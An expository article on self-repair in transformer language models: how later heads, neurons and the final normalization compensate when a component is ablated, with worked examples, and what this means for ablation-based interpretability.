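# Self-repair in language models and what it means for ablation-based interpretability

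## What self-repair is and how it is measured

Self-repair occurs in a language model when a researcher disables one part of the trained model and later parts change their output, so that the prediction suffers less than the lost contribution would suggest. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal components. Much of the field's evidence comes from ablation, in which a researcher disables a component, runs the model again and takes the damage to the prediction as a measure of what the component did. Self-repair makes this a poor measure because removing a component that contributed a lot can do little damage.

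An early case came from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it continues a text like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They traced the answer to three attention heads, small units that copy information forward from earlier words. These heads attend to "Mary" and raise the model's score for "Mary" as the next word more strongly than any other heads do. When the researchers disabled all three at once, the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little to the answer before now supplied it.

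Ablating the three heads hardly changes the model's answer, but measuring what they write shows that they are its main source. Understanding how both measurements can be correct requires a rough picture of how a transformer adds up its prediction.

### How a transformer builds a prediction

A transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each position in the text has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and all the outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

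Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads (12 in GPT-2 Small) that run in parallel. Their outputs add, so a researcher can treat each head separately. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small and 11,008 in Llama-7B. A component is anything that adds to the residual stream, whether a neuron, a head or an entire layer.

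After the last layer, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. This step is called LayerNorm, or RMSNorm in models that use a simpler variant, and the divisor is called the LayerNorm scale. A final matrix, the unembedding, then turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a last function converts the logits to probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 12, 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as 13, 11 and 9. Studies of self-repair therefore usually centre the logits so that their average is zero, which turns both examples into 2, 0 and −2. Without centring, an ablation that lowered every logit by the same amount would look like damage to the correct token even though the probabilities had not changed.

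### Direct effect and ablation effect

Because the stream is a sum, the logit of the correct next token is a sum too. Let C₁ to Cₙ be the outputs of all the components at the last position, S the LayerNorm scale, and w the unembedding vector for the correct token. Then, apart from a constant,

logit = (w · C₁)/S + (w · C₂)/S + … + (w · Cₙ)/S

Each term is the direct effect of one component, which is how much the component's own output raises or lowers the correct token's logit when later components and the scale are held at their values from the undisturbed run. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 adds half a logit, which multiplies by about 1.65 the correct token's odds against any token whose logit the head doesn't change. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that a head's direct effect often counts as significant when it is above 1, and that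 in rare cases it reaches 4.

A head can also matter with little or no direct effect. In the IOI task, some heads write information that later heads use to determine where they attend. The model's performance depends on these earlier heads, although they add very little to the logit for "Mary" directly. Ablation is meant to capture such indirect contributions as well. The researcher replaces the component's output during the run and lets all later components recompute their outputs. The resulting change in the logit is the ablation effect, also called the total effect.

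Ablation methods differ in what they put in the component's place. Zero ablation simply inserts a vector of zeros, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think zero is a neutral state for the model. Wang and colleagues suspected that later components rely on the average output as a kind of built-in constant, so they used mean ablation, which inserts the component's average output over some set of texts. This keeps information that is constant across those texts, such as the fact that a head is passing on a name, and removes information that varies, such as which name it is. Resample ablation inserts the output the same component produced on a different text. That vector does occur in the model, but it carries the other text's content, so a single replacement is weak evidence and researchers average the effects of many. Because the model is nonlinear,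 this average can differ from the effect of inserting the average vector, which is what mean ablation measures.

### The definition, with an example

Suppose that no later component responded to the ablation and the LayerNorm scale stayed put. The logit would then change by exactly as much as the head's direct effect changed. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the departure from that:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

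In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Replacing the head's output with one from unrelated text, which has almost no direct effect on that logit, changes the head's direct effect by about −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning that the rest of the model made up for 0.3 of the 0.5 logits lost from the head. Varying the change in the logit for the same head gives the range of possible results.

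| Change in the head's direct effect | Change in the logit | Self-repair | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no repair |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | partial repair |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | full repair |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection |
| −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | breakage |

In the last row, the logit fell by more than the head had been contributing, which means that later components were relying on the head's output and did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and set it aside. A negative value can also indicate repair, because some heads push the correct token down. If such a head has a direct effect of −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the later components have again undone part of the ablation. Interpreting the sign of self-repair therefore requires knowing the sign of the head's original direct effect.

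### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues saw compensation in one small model on one narrow task. They guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. They left open whether it also happened in other models or on other tasks.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention and MLP layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. They expected a layer's ablation effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes what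 the layer wrote and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect.

To find the cause, "The Hydra Effect" measured the direct effect of every layer before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 push the favoured token up much more than it had in the intact model. Most other attention layers hardly changed, and late MLP layers, which had been pushing the token down, did so less. The paper's title refers to the increase in the later attention layer, by analogy with the mythical hydra, which grows new heads when one is cut off.

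Over the full set of prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up all the later changes and compared the total with the direct effect they had removed. At middle layers, the later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a direct effect of one logit lowered the final logit by only about 0.3. A straight line relating the two quantities fit best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how predictable the response was from prompt to prompt, not how much of the effect it restored. From layer 14 onward the slope of the line stayed below one, so on average the later layers repaired only part of the damage. Early layers did not fit this pattern, because ablating them has a large effect even though they have almost no direct effect to restore.

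DeepMind had trained this model without dropout or any similar technique, yet it still compensated for missing components. Dropout, the explanation Wang and colleagues had offered, therefore cannot be the general cause of self-repair, though it might strengthen the effect in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would reward robustness as dropout does.

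### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire attention layer is a large intervention, and prompts that ask for facts are a small part of what a model processes, so Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs after the loss of a single head on text of any kind. They used resample ablation on one head at a time, with text from The Pile, the Pythia models' training dataset. They ran 1 million tokens through the Pythia models and GPT-2 Small and Medium, and fewer through other models, including Llama-7B.

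A plot for Pythia-1B compares each head's direct effect with the change in the logit after ablation, both averaged over all tokens. Heads without repair should lie on a diagonal, where the logit falls by exactly the direct effect. Many heads lie between that diagonal and the line of no change, including some in the last layer. In Pythia's design, no head or MLP layer comes after these, so only the final normalization can make up the difference.

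Most of a head's direct effect occurs on a few tokens, so an average over all tokens consists largely of cases where the head contributes nothing. For their main comparison, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, about 20,000 out of a million. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in every model family and size they tested. The amount varied considerably between heads, even within a layer. On average the repair was incomplete, and ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable drop.

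Averages made self-repair look more orderly than it was. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads appeared to be repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied by token from almost none to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model scored the correct token higher without the head. For the other two heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. One of these two had large direct effects on many tokens, so weak direct effects cannot explain the lack of a pattern. Rushing and Nanda had hoped that ablating single heads instead of whole layers would remove the scatter that McGrath and colleagues saw at many layers, but it did not. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism and follows no simple rule.

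### What averaging and selection do to the numbers

Averaging over tokens can hide differences in self-repair. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 on the logit for each of two tokens. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 1 for the first token, which means there was no repair, and raises it by 1 for the second, which means repair was twice the amount needed to offset the loss. The average change is zero, which looks like perfect repair.

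Expressing repair as a share of the direct effect makes matters worse. If the direct effect is 0.01 and later components shift the logit by 0.2, the share is 2,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate the average. When Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of the repair came from LayerNorm, they handled this problem by keeping only the top tokens and clipping every share to between 0 and 100%. Clipping stops extreme shares from distorting the average, but it discards breakage and overcorrection. The clipped average is also ambiguous, since 50% could mean half repair on every token or full repair on half of them.

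Measuring self-repair on only the top 2% of tokens by direct effect shows what happens when a head that strongly promotes the correct token is ablated. It reveals little about the other 98% of tokens, including those where the head pushes the correct token down. The selection also favours large values of self-repair, because the formula includes the head's lost direct effect and a fixed rate of repair restores more logits when that loss is larger. If a head's ablation effect is unrelated to its direct effect, choosing the tokens with the largest direct effect will produce high self-repair almost automatically. Rushing and Nanda suggest that such a head may be almost fully repaired, but its direct effect may also simply be a bad guide to what it does. Finally, when one head strongly promotes a token, other components often promote it too, and Rushing and Nanda note that this enlarges the contribution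 from LayerNorm in particular.

### How much of the noise comes from the ablation

Some of the variation in measured self-repair may come from the ablation method. McGrath and colleagues had already found that the result of a resample ablation varied substantially with the text that supplied the replacement, and that a stable result took a fair number of replacements. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built on this to directly challenge the conclusion that self-repair is inherently noisy. They argue that every ablation removes some amount of signal, and that with the usual methods the researcher neither chooses nor knows the amount.

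Ahmad and colleagues use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about truth. On their proposed scale, the intact value 3 is a dose of +1, the midpoint is 0 and the false statement's value is −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model past the signal for "false" instead of only removing the signal for "true". On another pair, with values of 3 and −3, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 0. The dose from zero ablation therefore varies between pairs, as does the dose from mean ablation. In resample ablation, the dose depends on the text that supplies the replacement value.

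When Ahmad and colleagues set the dose themselves, much of the disorder went away. They tested 81 downstream directions (neurons and similar small units) in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed nearly in proportion to the dose. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at held-out doses with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. This is good evidence that an uncontrolled ablation can make a regular response look erratic, but it does not show that the scatter on The Pile has the same source. The experiments cover one true-or-false task, where the dose is defined using each statement's exact opposite, which a random token of web text does not have.

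### Larger models and other kinds of damage

Rushing and Nanda found repair at every model size they tried, but they did not compare models after equal damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using the IOI task and six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name until the lost direct effect reached 0.5 logits, then measured the gap between the scores of the two names. In the smallest model, the gap ended about 0.05 logits above where it started, a slight overcorrection. In the largest, it ended about 0.38 logits below, so the rest of the network had made up only about a quarter of the loss. The study used fixed prompt templates and one training run per size, so it is unclear how general the trend is. The result is still a reason not to assume that the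 Hydra study's 70%, or any other figure from a single model, holds for other models.

The same work shows that self-repair can occur without removing a component outright. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, using deliberately poor settings. This is a crude version of the compression that makes models cheaper to run. The heads kept working, but their combined direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, while the output fell by 0.54. By the definition above, self-repair was the difference, 1.16 logits.

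### What the measure leaves out

Rushing and Nanda note that their work covers only the repair of direct effects on logits, which they call a strong limitation. Suppose an early head has no direct effect and only passes information to later heads. Without that information the model would lose 4 logits, but another head recovers part of it, so the loss is only 2. The formula gives −2 − 0 = −2, which counts as breakage even though the other head compensated. McGrath and colleagues listed this as an open question, asking whether there is a Hydra effect for intermediate features.

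Direct effects also favour late components, because few layers remain to modify the stream before the model reads it out. In one model that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined, the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 strongest components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, only slightly more than the 29% changed by removing the 16 strongest from the earlier half. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this bias explains why earlier studies found their compensating components only in late layers. The same caution applies to the finding that self-repair is common among later heads, since direct effects mainly capture the contributions of those heads. The finding leaves open how much repair happens in earlier layers.

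## How the final normalization step hides part of an ablation

Rushing and Nanda expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair, but self-repair also occurs when heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B are ablated, and no such components come after them. The heads and MLP in each Pythia layer read the same residual stream in parallel, so the last MLP doesn't receive the output of the last heads. The final normalization is therefore the only possible source of the repair.

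Rushing and Nanda tested the role of normalization by ablating a head while holding all later components at their outputs from the unablated run. When they let the LayerNorm scale adjust to the ablated residual stream, the logit recovered noticeably compared with a run where they also froze the scale.

### Why removing a head shrinks the stream

The LayerNorm scale is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Let h be the head's output and r the sum of everything else in the stream. Then

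|r + h|² = |r|² + 2(r · h) + |h|²

Removing the head's output h from the residual stream r + h leaves r. Since |r + h|² = |r|² + 2r·h + |h|², r is shorter than r + h unless h points against r strongly enough for 2r·h to outweigh |h|². Rushing and Nanda suggest that the outputs of different components often point in similar directions, especially on tokens where the head has a large direct effect.

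Suppose the stream has length 100 and the head's output has length 10, with a cosine of 0.25 between them. Subtracting the head's output reduces the squared length from 10,000 to 10,000 − 500 + 100 = 9,600, so the new length is about 98. The scale falls by the same proportion, so if S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, S/S′ is about 1.02. Because the model divides by the smaller scale, everything left in the stream is about 2% larger after normalization than it would have been without the ablation.

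### The effect on the logit

For a last-layer head in a parallel model, the effect on the logit follows from a few lines of algebra. Let x be the full stream, w the unembedding vector for the correct token and Δh the change in the head's output. Leaving out the constant as before,

logit before = (w · x)/S

logit after = (w · (x + Δh))/S′ = (S/S′) × [(w · x)/S + (w · Δh)/S]

The first term in the brackets is the original logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

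change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, ablation reduces a head's direct effect from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.23, even though no other component has changed its output.

Subtracting the change in direct effect from both sides shows what determines the amount of repair:

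self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + change in direct effect)

In the example, the repair is 2% of the 11.5 logits that remain. Its size depends mainly on the total logit and hardly on the head's contribution. For the same logit and the same change in scale, the repaired share of a head's direct effect therefore varies widely between heads with different direct effects.

| Direct effect removed | Change in the logit | Self-repair | Self-repair as a share of the direct effect |
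|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.23 | 46% |
| 0.1 | +0.14 | 0.24 | 238% |

In the last row, the logit rises even though the ablated head was promoting the correct token. With these numbers, that happens for any direct effect between 0 and about 0.24. For tokens with a negative logit, which the model scores below average, a smaller scale instead pushes the logit further down.

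This kind of repair does not replace the information the head supplied. The smaller scale multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the model more confident but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 11.7 and the head does not affect it directly. Before the ablation, the correct token leads by 0.3. Afterwards, the correct token's logit is 11.73 and the rival's is 11.93, so the rival leads by 0.2. Under the definition, 0.23 of the lost 0.5 logits is repaired, even though the model now ranks the wrong token higher.

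### Zero, mean and resample ablation compared

Rushing and Nanda measured how often the scale falls by ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, L11H2, over 1 million tokens of The Pile and keeping the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. The scale fell (S/S′ > 1) on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

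The order makes sense given what each method puts back into the stream. Zero ablation adds nothing. Mean ablation adds a vector that is usually shorter than the individual outputs, because they partly cancel when averaged. Resample ablation adds a vector of normal length, but it is unlikely to line up with the rest of the stream. In the example above, a replacement of length 10 at right angles to the remaining stream would increase the stream's length from 98.0 to 98.5, and S/S′ would be about 1.015 instead of 1.02.

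For another last-layer head of the same model, zero ablation raised the correct logit on some tokens where the head's direct effect was positive. Rushing and Nanda report that ablating a last-layer head can reduce the norm of the residual stream by around 5%. If the logit is 12 and the direct effect is 0.5, a 5% reduction would raise the logit by about 0.1. They picked these two heads because the effect is clear in them, and other heads behave differently. In GPT-2 Small, zero ablation changed the scale more than the other two methods did for one last-layer head, while all three methods changed it by similar amounts for another.

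Some interventions lengthen the stream, which puts S/S′ below 1. In their true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the value of one or two important neurons with the value from the opposite statement and measured S/S′ in versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Across the three models and two kinds of statement, the ratio ranged from 0.992 to 1.080 and was below 1 in three of the six cases. When they pushed the neurons far beyond the value from the opposite statement, the ratio fell as low as 0.89.

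A deletion only removes a signal, but a swap also adds one pointing the other way. A small shift against the stream's prevailing direction shortens the stream, but a large enough shift lengthens it because the shift's own length dominates. Normalization therefore accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues audited in this task. They warn that this result does not carry over to ablations that delete a component, which they expect to shrink the stream.

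### The 30% figure

Rushing and Nanda also tried to estimate how much normalization contributes to self-repair across many heads and models. For each ablation, they added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, measured at the original scale, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalization. Each layer also normalizes the stream before reading it, but any change at that step alters the layer's own output, so it counts as a response of the layer's heads or neurons. They then divided the normalization part by the ablated head's direct effect, using the top 2% of tokens and clipping each token's share to between 0 and 100%. This share averaged around 30% in many layers of most models.

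The paper is inconsistent about what the 30% is a percentage of. The reported calculation gives it as a share of the head's direct effect, but the introduction and discussion present it as a share of the self-repair. These shares can differ widely. If a head with a direct effect of 1 logit is ablated and the model recovers 0.6 logits, 0.3 of them through normalization, then normalization has restored 30% of the direct effect but supplied half of the repair. The appendix mentions a third possibility, that normalization restores more than the head's whole direct effect in about 30% of cases.

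Clipping can also raise the average. Suppose the share is +40% on half the tokens and −40% on the other half, so that normalization restores nothing on average. Clipping turns the negative values into zeros, and the average becomes 20%. The upper limit lowers the average by cutting values like the 238% in the table to 100%. But if the shares scatter evenly around a low value, more of them fall below 0 than rise above 100%, so the clipped average is too high. For L11H2, negative shares were probably uncommon, because the stream shrank on nine out of ten tokens. The bias could be larger for heads with a less consistent effect on the scale.

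Repair is hard to express as a share of the direct effect, so Rushing and Nanda call the 30% figure directional, meaning it indicates that normalization matters but doesn't measure precisely how much.

Gupta and colleagues averaged the effect in logits instead of using per-token shares. When they removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect from the name-retrieving heads of six Pythia models, the final normalization restored 0.009 to 0.120 logits. This was about 1 to 15% of the loss and 3 to 18% of the total repair. In GPT-2 XL, the normalization never restored more than 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the damage once they ablated more than about 140 heads.

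These values are well below 30%, partly because the two studies measured different quantities. Gupta and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of two names, which was about 4 logits in the intact Pythia models. The same change in scale adds only a third as much to a gap of 4 as to a logit of 12. A percentage for normalization therefore means little without knowing what was measured, and neither study gives a figure that would hold for language models in general.

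### A repair that depends on the definition

Normalization contributes to self-repair only because the usual definition of direct effect assumes a fixed scale. McGrath and colleagues held the scale at its value from the undisturbed run because the logits are then a simple sum of the layers' contributions. A researcher could instead subtract the head's output from the final stream, recalculate the scale and take the resulting drop in the logit as the direct effect. In the worked example, the direct effect would then be 0.27 instead of 0.5. Ablating the head also lowers the logit by 0.27, so self-repair would be zero. With this definition, none of the last-layer heads in the Pythia models would show self-repair.

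However, these recalculated effects no longer add up to the logit, and they can be hard to interpret. If a head writes nothing in the direction of the correct token, but removing it shrinks the scale so that S/S′ is 1.02, a logit of 12 would rise to 12.24 without the head. The head's direct effect would therefore be −0.24. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* already treated normalization as a variable scaling that researchers could mostly set aside. This is reasonable when the scale barely changes, because it lets researchers conveniently add up the effects.

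In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two definitions for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of The Pile. The fixed-scale estimate differed from the recalculated effect, which they treat as exact, by 49% of the recalculated effect's average size (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%). The fixed scale is therefore a poor approximation for many heads. The 49% is not the share of an ablation that normalization repairs, because it counts errors in both directions and is not limited to tokens with large direct effects.

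Even when researchers only want to rank heads, recalculating the final normalization scale after each removal can change the order, because removing a long output that lines up with the residual stream shifts the scale more than removing a short one does. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that the final rescaling is about the same for all heads at a given step, so it changes the size of their scores but not their order. That is true when all the scores are divided by a shared scale.

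### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small, and the error fell to 0%. This was guaranteed because the two definitions are algebraically identical when the divisor is constant. The error was 58% in a control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, so the extra training alone did not make the estimate more accurate.

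To remove LayerNorm, researchers replaced the variable divisor with a constant equal to its average value. Doing this throughout the model at once ruined its performance, so they replaced one normalization step at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. They did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 and compared the models' cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the filtered Pile, removing LayerNorm increased the loss only slightly.

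| Model | Loss of the original | Loss without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

The filtering matters for the largest model. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

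In models without LayerNorm, the final normalization cannot produce self-repair, so any repair that remains after an ablation must come from later heads and neurons. However, these models are all more confident in their predictions than the originals, apparently in part because the originals use LayerNorm's scale to regulate confidence. GPT-2 Medium has a few neurons in its last MLP layer that affect all the logits about equally and work mainly through LayerNorm. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the original model's loss increased, but the loss of the version without LayerNorm did not change.

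The scale is thus part of how the original model computes its predictions. Freezing it during an ablation removes this source of self-repair, and in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) this also made backup heads easier to identify. However, freezing the scale prevents the model from adjusting its confidence in the usual way.

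## How later neurons, heads and layers compensate

Some self-repair comes from the final normalization, and the rest comes from later components whose output changes after an ablation. A component that was lowering the correct token's logit can stop lowering it (release), or one that was contributing little can start raising it (takeover). Both can produce the same measured self-repair, because the definition counts only the change in the later component's contribution.

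Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the correct token. In release, a later component responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In takeover, the later component adds nothing while the head is active and adds 0.7 once the head is ablated.

| | Later component before ablation | Later component after ablation | Head and later component together, before | Together, after | Change in the logit |
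|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Takeover | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Self-repair is 0.7 in both rows, so researchers have to measure the later component's direct effect in the intact model to tell the two cases apart. Some components combine both cases, with a direct effect that is negative in the intact model and positive after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda call it erasure when a later component subtracts from a head's contribution, and anti-erasure when that subtraction disappears after the head is ablated. Erasure requires the later component to respond to the head itself. If an earlier component drives both, ablating the head leaves the subtraction in place, so no self-repair occurs.

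### Neurons that stop opposing the head

The Hydra study had found that late MLP layers push the favoured token down less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. In Pythia-160M they ablated L10H11 (head 11 of layer 10), which comes just before the final MLP layer. For each of the tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most, they picked out the neuron with the largest repair. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. The MLP layer as a whole almost always raised the correct token's logit, so measuring only the entire layer would have hidden these neurons' negative effects.

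They also ablated one late head in each of four models, using the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect. On more than 40% of these tokens in Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of head L30H8's direct effect. That is a lot for one neuron out of 11,008, but the top neuron could differ from token to token, and the largest of 11,008 changes would stand out even if the changes were random.

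The repairing neurons varied from text to text. When Rushing and Nanda ranked the neurons that repaired most for L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens, though the same neurons often recurred within a single prompt. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to suppression neurons, which lower the scores of groups of related tokens. If that is right, the neurons that counteract a head depend on which token the head promotes.

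A few strong neurons also account for only part of the layer's response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of neurons in the final MLP layer hardly respond to the ablation, while the other 40% shift slightly, some up and some down. These small shifts largely cancel, but their total is large enough that the repair from the top neurons can exceed the head's whole direct effect. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron typically opposed the correct token before the ablation, so anti-erasure doesn't describe the other strong repairers in that model.

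### Copy suppression

Attention heads can stop suppressing a token in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head L10H7 of GPT-2 Small, which lowers a token's logit when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

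The head's weights explain this behaviour. A stream that predicts a token contains something close to that token's unembedding vector. When McDougall and colleagues computed the head's attention from this vector alone, the head attended most strongly to the matching token for about 96% of the vocabulary. They then calculated the head's output when it attends to a given token. For about 85% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. On web text, an ablation that kept only copy suppression preserved 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

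In the IOI task, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, suppress "Mary" in response to the three heads that supply it, known as name movers. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much the ablation changed each later head's direct contribution to the gap between the two names, and these two heads accounted for 39% of the total change. That total covers only later attention heads on one task, and excludes repair by neurons and normalization.

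The same two heads can also show takeover. Ablating L10H7 strengthens the prediction of a repeated token, so L11H10 suppresses that token more. Whether a head releases a token or takes over therefore depends on which component the researcher removes. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, which is further evidence that compensation does not require dropout.

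### Backup heads in the IOI task

Much of the remaining repair in the IOI task comes from backup heads. After ablating the name movers, Wang and colleagues gave this name to the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. Four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mainly copy "John", the wrong answer.

McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to the name that the name movers are copying. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it. The suppressing heads do the opposite and attend to the name more when the name movers copy it. The two groups also seem to use different signals. When the researchers removed the direction that encodes the correct name from the signal reaching the later heads, most backup heads responded about as before, so the information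 that controls them must lie elsewhere in the name movers' output. The content of that information is still unknown.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports how much the backups contribute. Ablating the three name movers reduced the gap between the two names by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers ablated the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the gap shrank by a further 0.57 logits, so the model relies on the backups' response. That loss is only about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had added, perhaps because other components compensated in turn. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each group alone.

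In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested the heads one at a time. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar prompt containing three unrelated names and measured how far the gap fell. They did this first with the name movers intact and then with them ablated. The effect of L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, as expected of a backup head. The effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 changed by at most 0.02, although these are three of the four backups that most resemble name movers. L11H2 went from harming the answer to helping it, as its effect rose from −0.36 to 0.24.

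These results are compatible with the rise from 0.57 to 1.68, because the two studies measured different things. *Conditional Co-Ablation* added up what the eight heads write directly towards the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the model loses when each head is removed and later components have responded. A few heads could supply most of the combined rise. A head could also write more towards the answer without becoming more important, if later heads would make up for its loss. A head's presence on the list of backups is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on it after the name movers are gone.

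The effect of the suppressing head L10H7 changed even more, from −1.25 to 0.27. If the head had only stopped suppressing "Mary", its effect should have shrunk towards zero. Instead, the model did slightly better with the head than without it, so the loss of suppression alone does not explain the change.

### Is compensation a fixed response?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that all these cases have one explanation, which is that later components already oppose part of an important signal in the intact model, and an ablation reveals this opposition by removing the signal. Earlier studies could not test this idea because they only compared the model with and without the ablated component. In that comparison, a later component that switches on when a signal disappears can look identical to one that responds in proportion to the signal.

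Their graded intervention adds the states in between. In each of four models, they identified one or two core neurons that carry 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer on true-or-false statements. They varied the dose of these neurons from +1, the intact value, to −1, the opposite statement's value. At each dose, they replaced the value of a later neuron or similar unit with its value on the opposite statement. The resulting drop in the score gap between "true" and "false" is that unit's contribution. The straight line that fits 68 of the 81 units has this form:

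contribution = own part + slope × dose

The own part comes from sources other than the core neurons, and the slope shows how the unit responds to the core neurons' signal. For one Llama neuron on true statements, the own part is −0.011 and the slope is −0.032, so the line gives −0.043 in the intact model, −0.011 at dose 0 and +0.021 at dose −1. The neuron opposes the correct answer in the intact model, opposes it less at dose 0 and supports it at dose −1, while its response to the signal stays the same. Release and takeover can therefore be the same linear response at different doses.

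Of the 68 units, 52 have a negative slope, so their contribution rises as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. The other 16 pass the signal on, so their contribution falls as it weakens, which adds to the damage.

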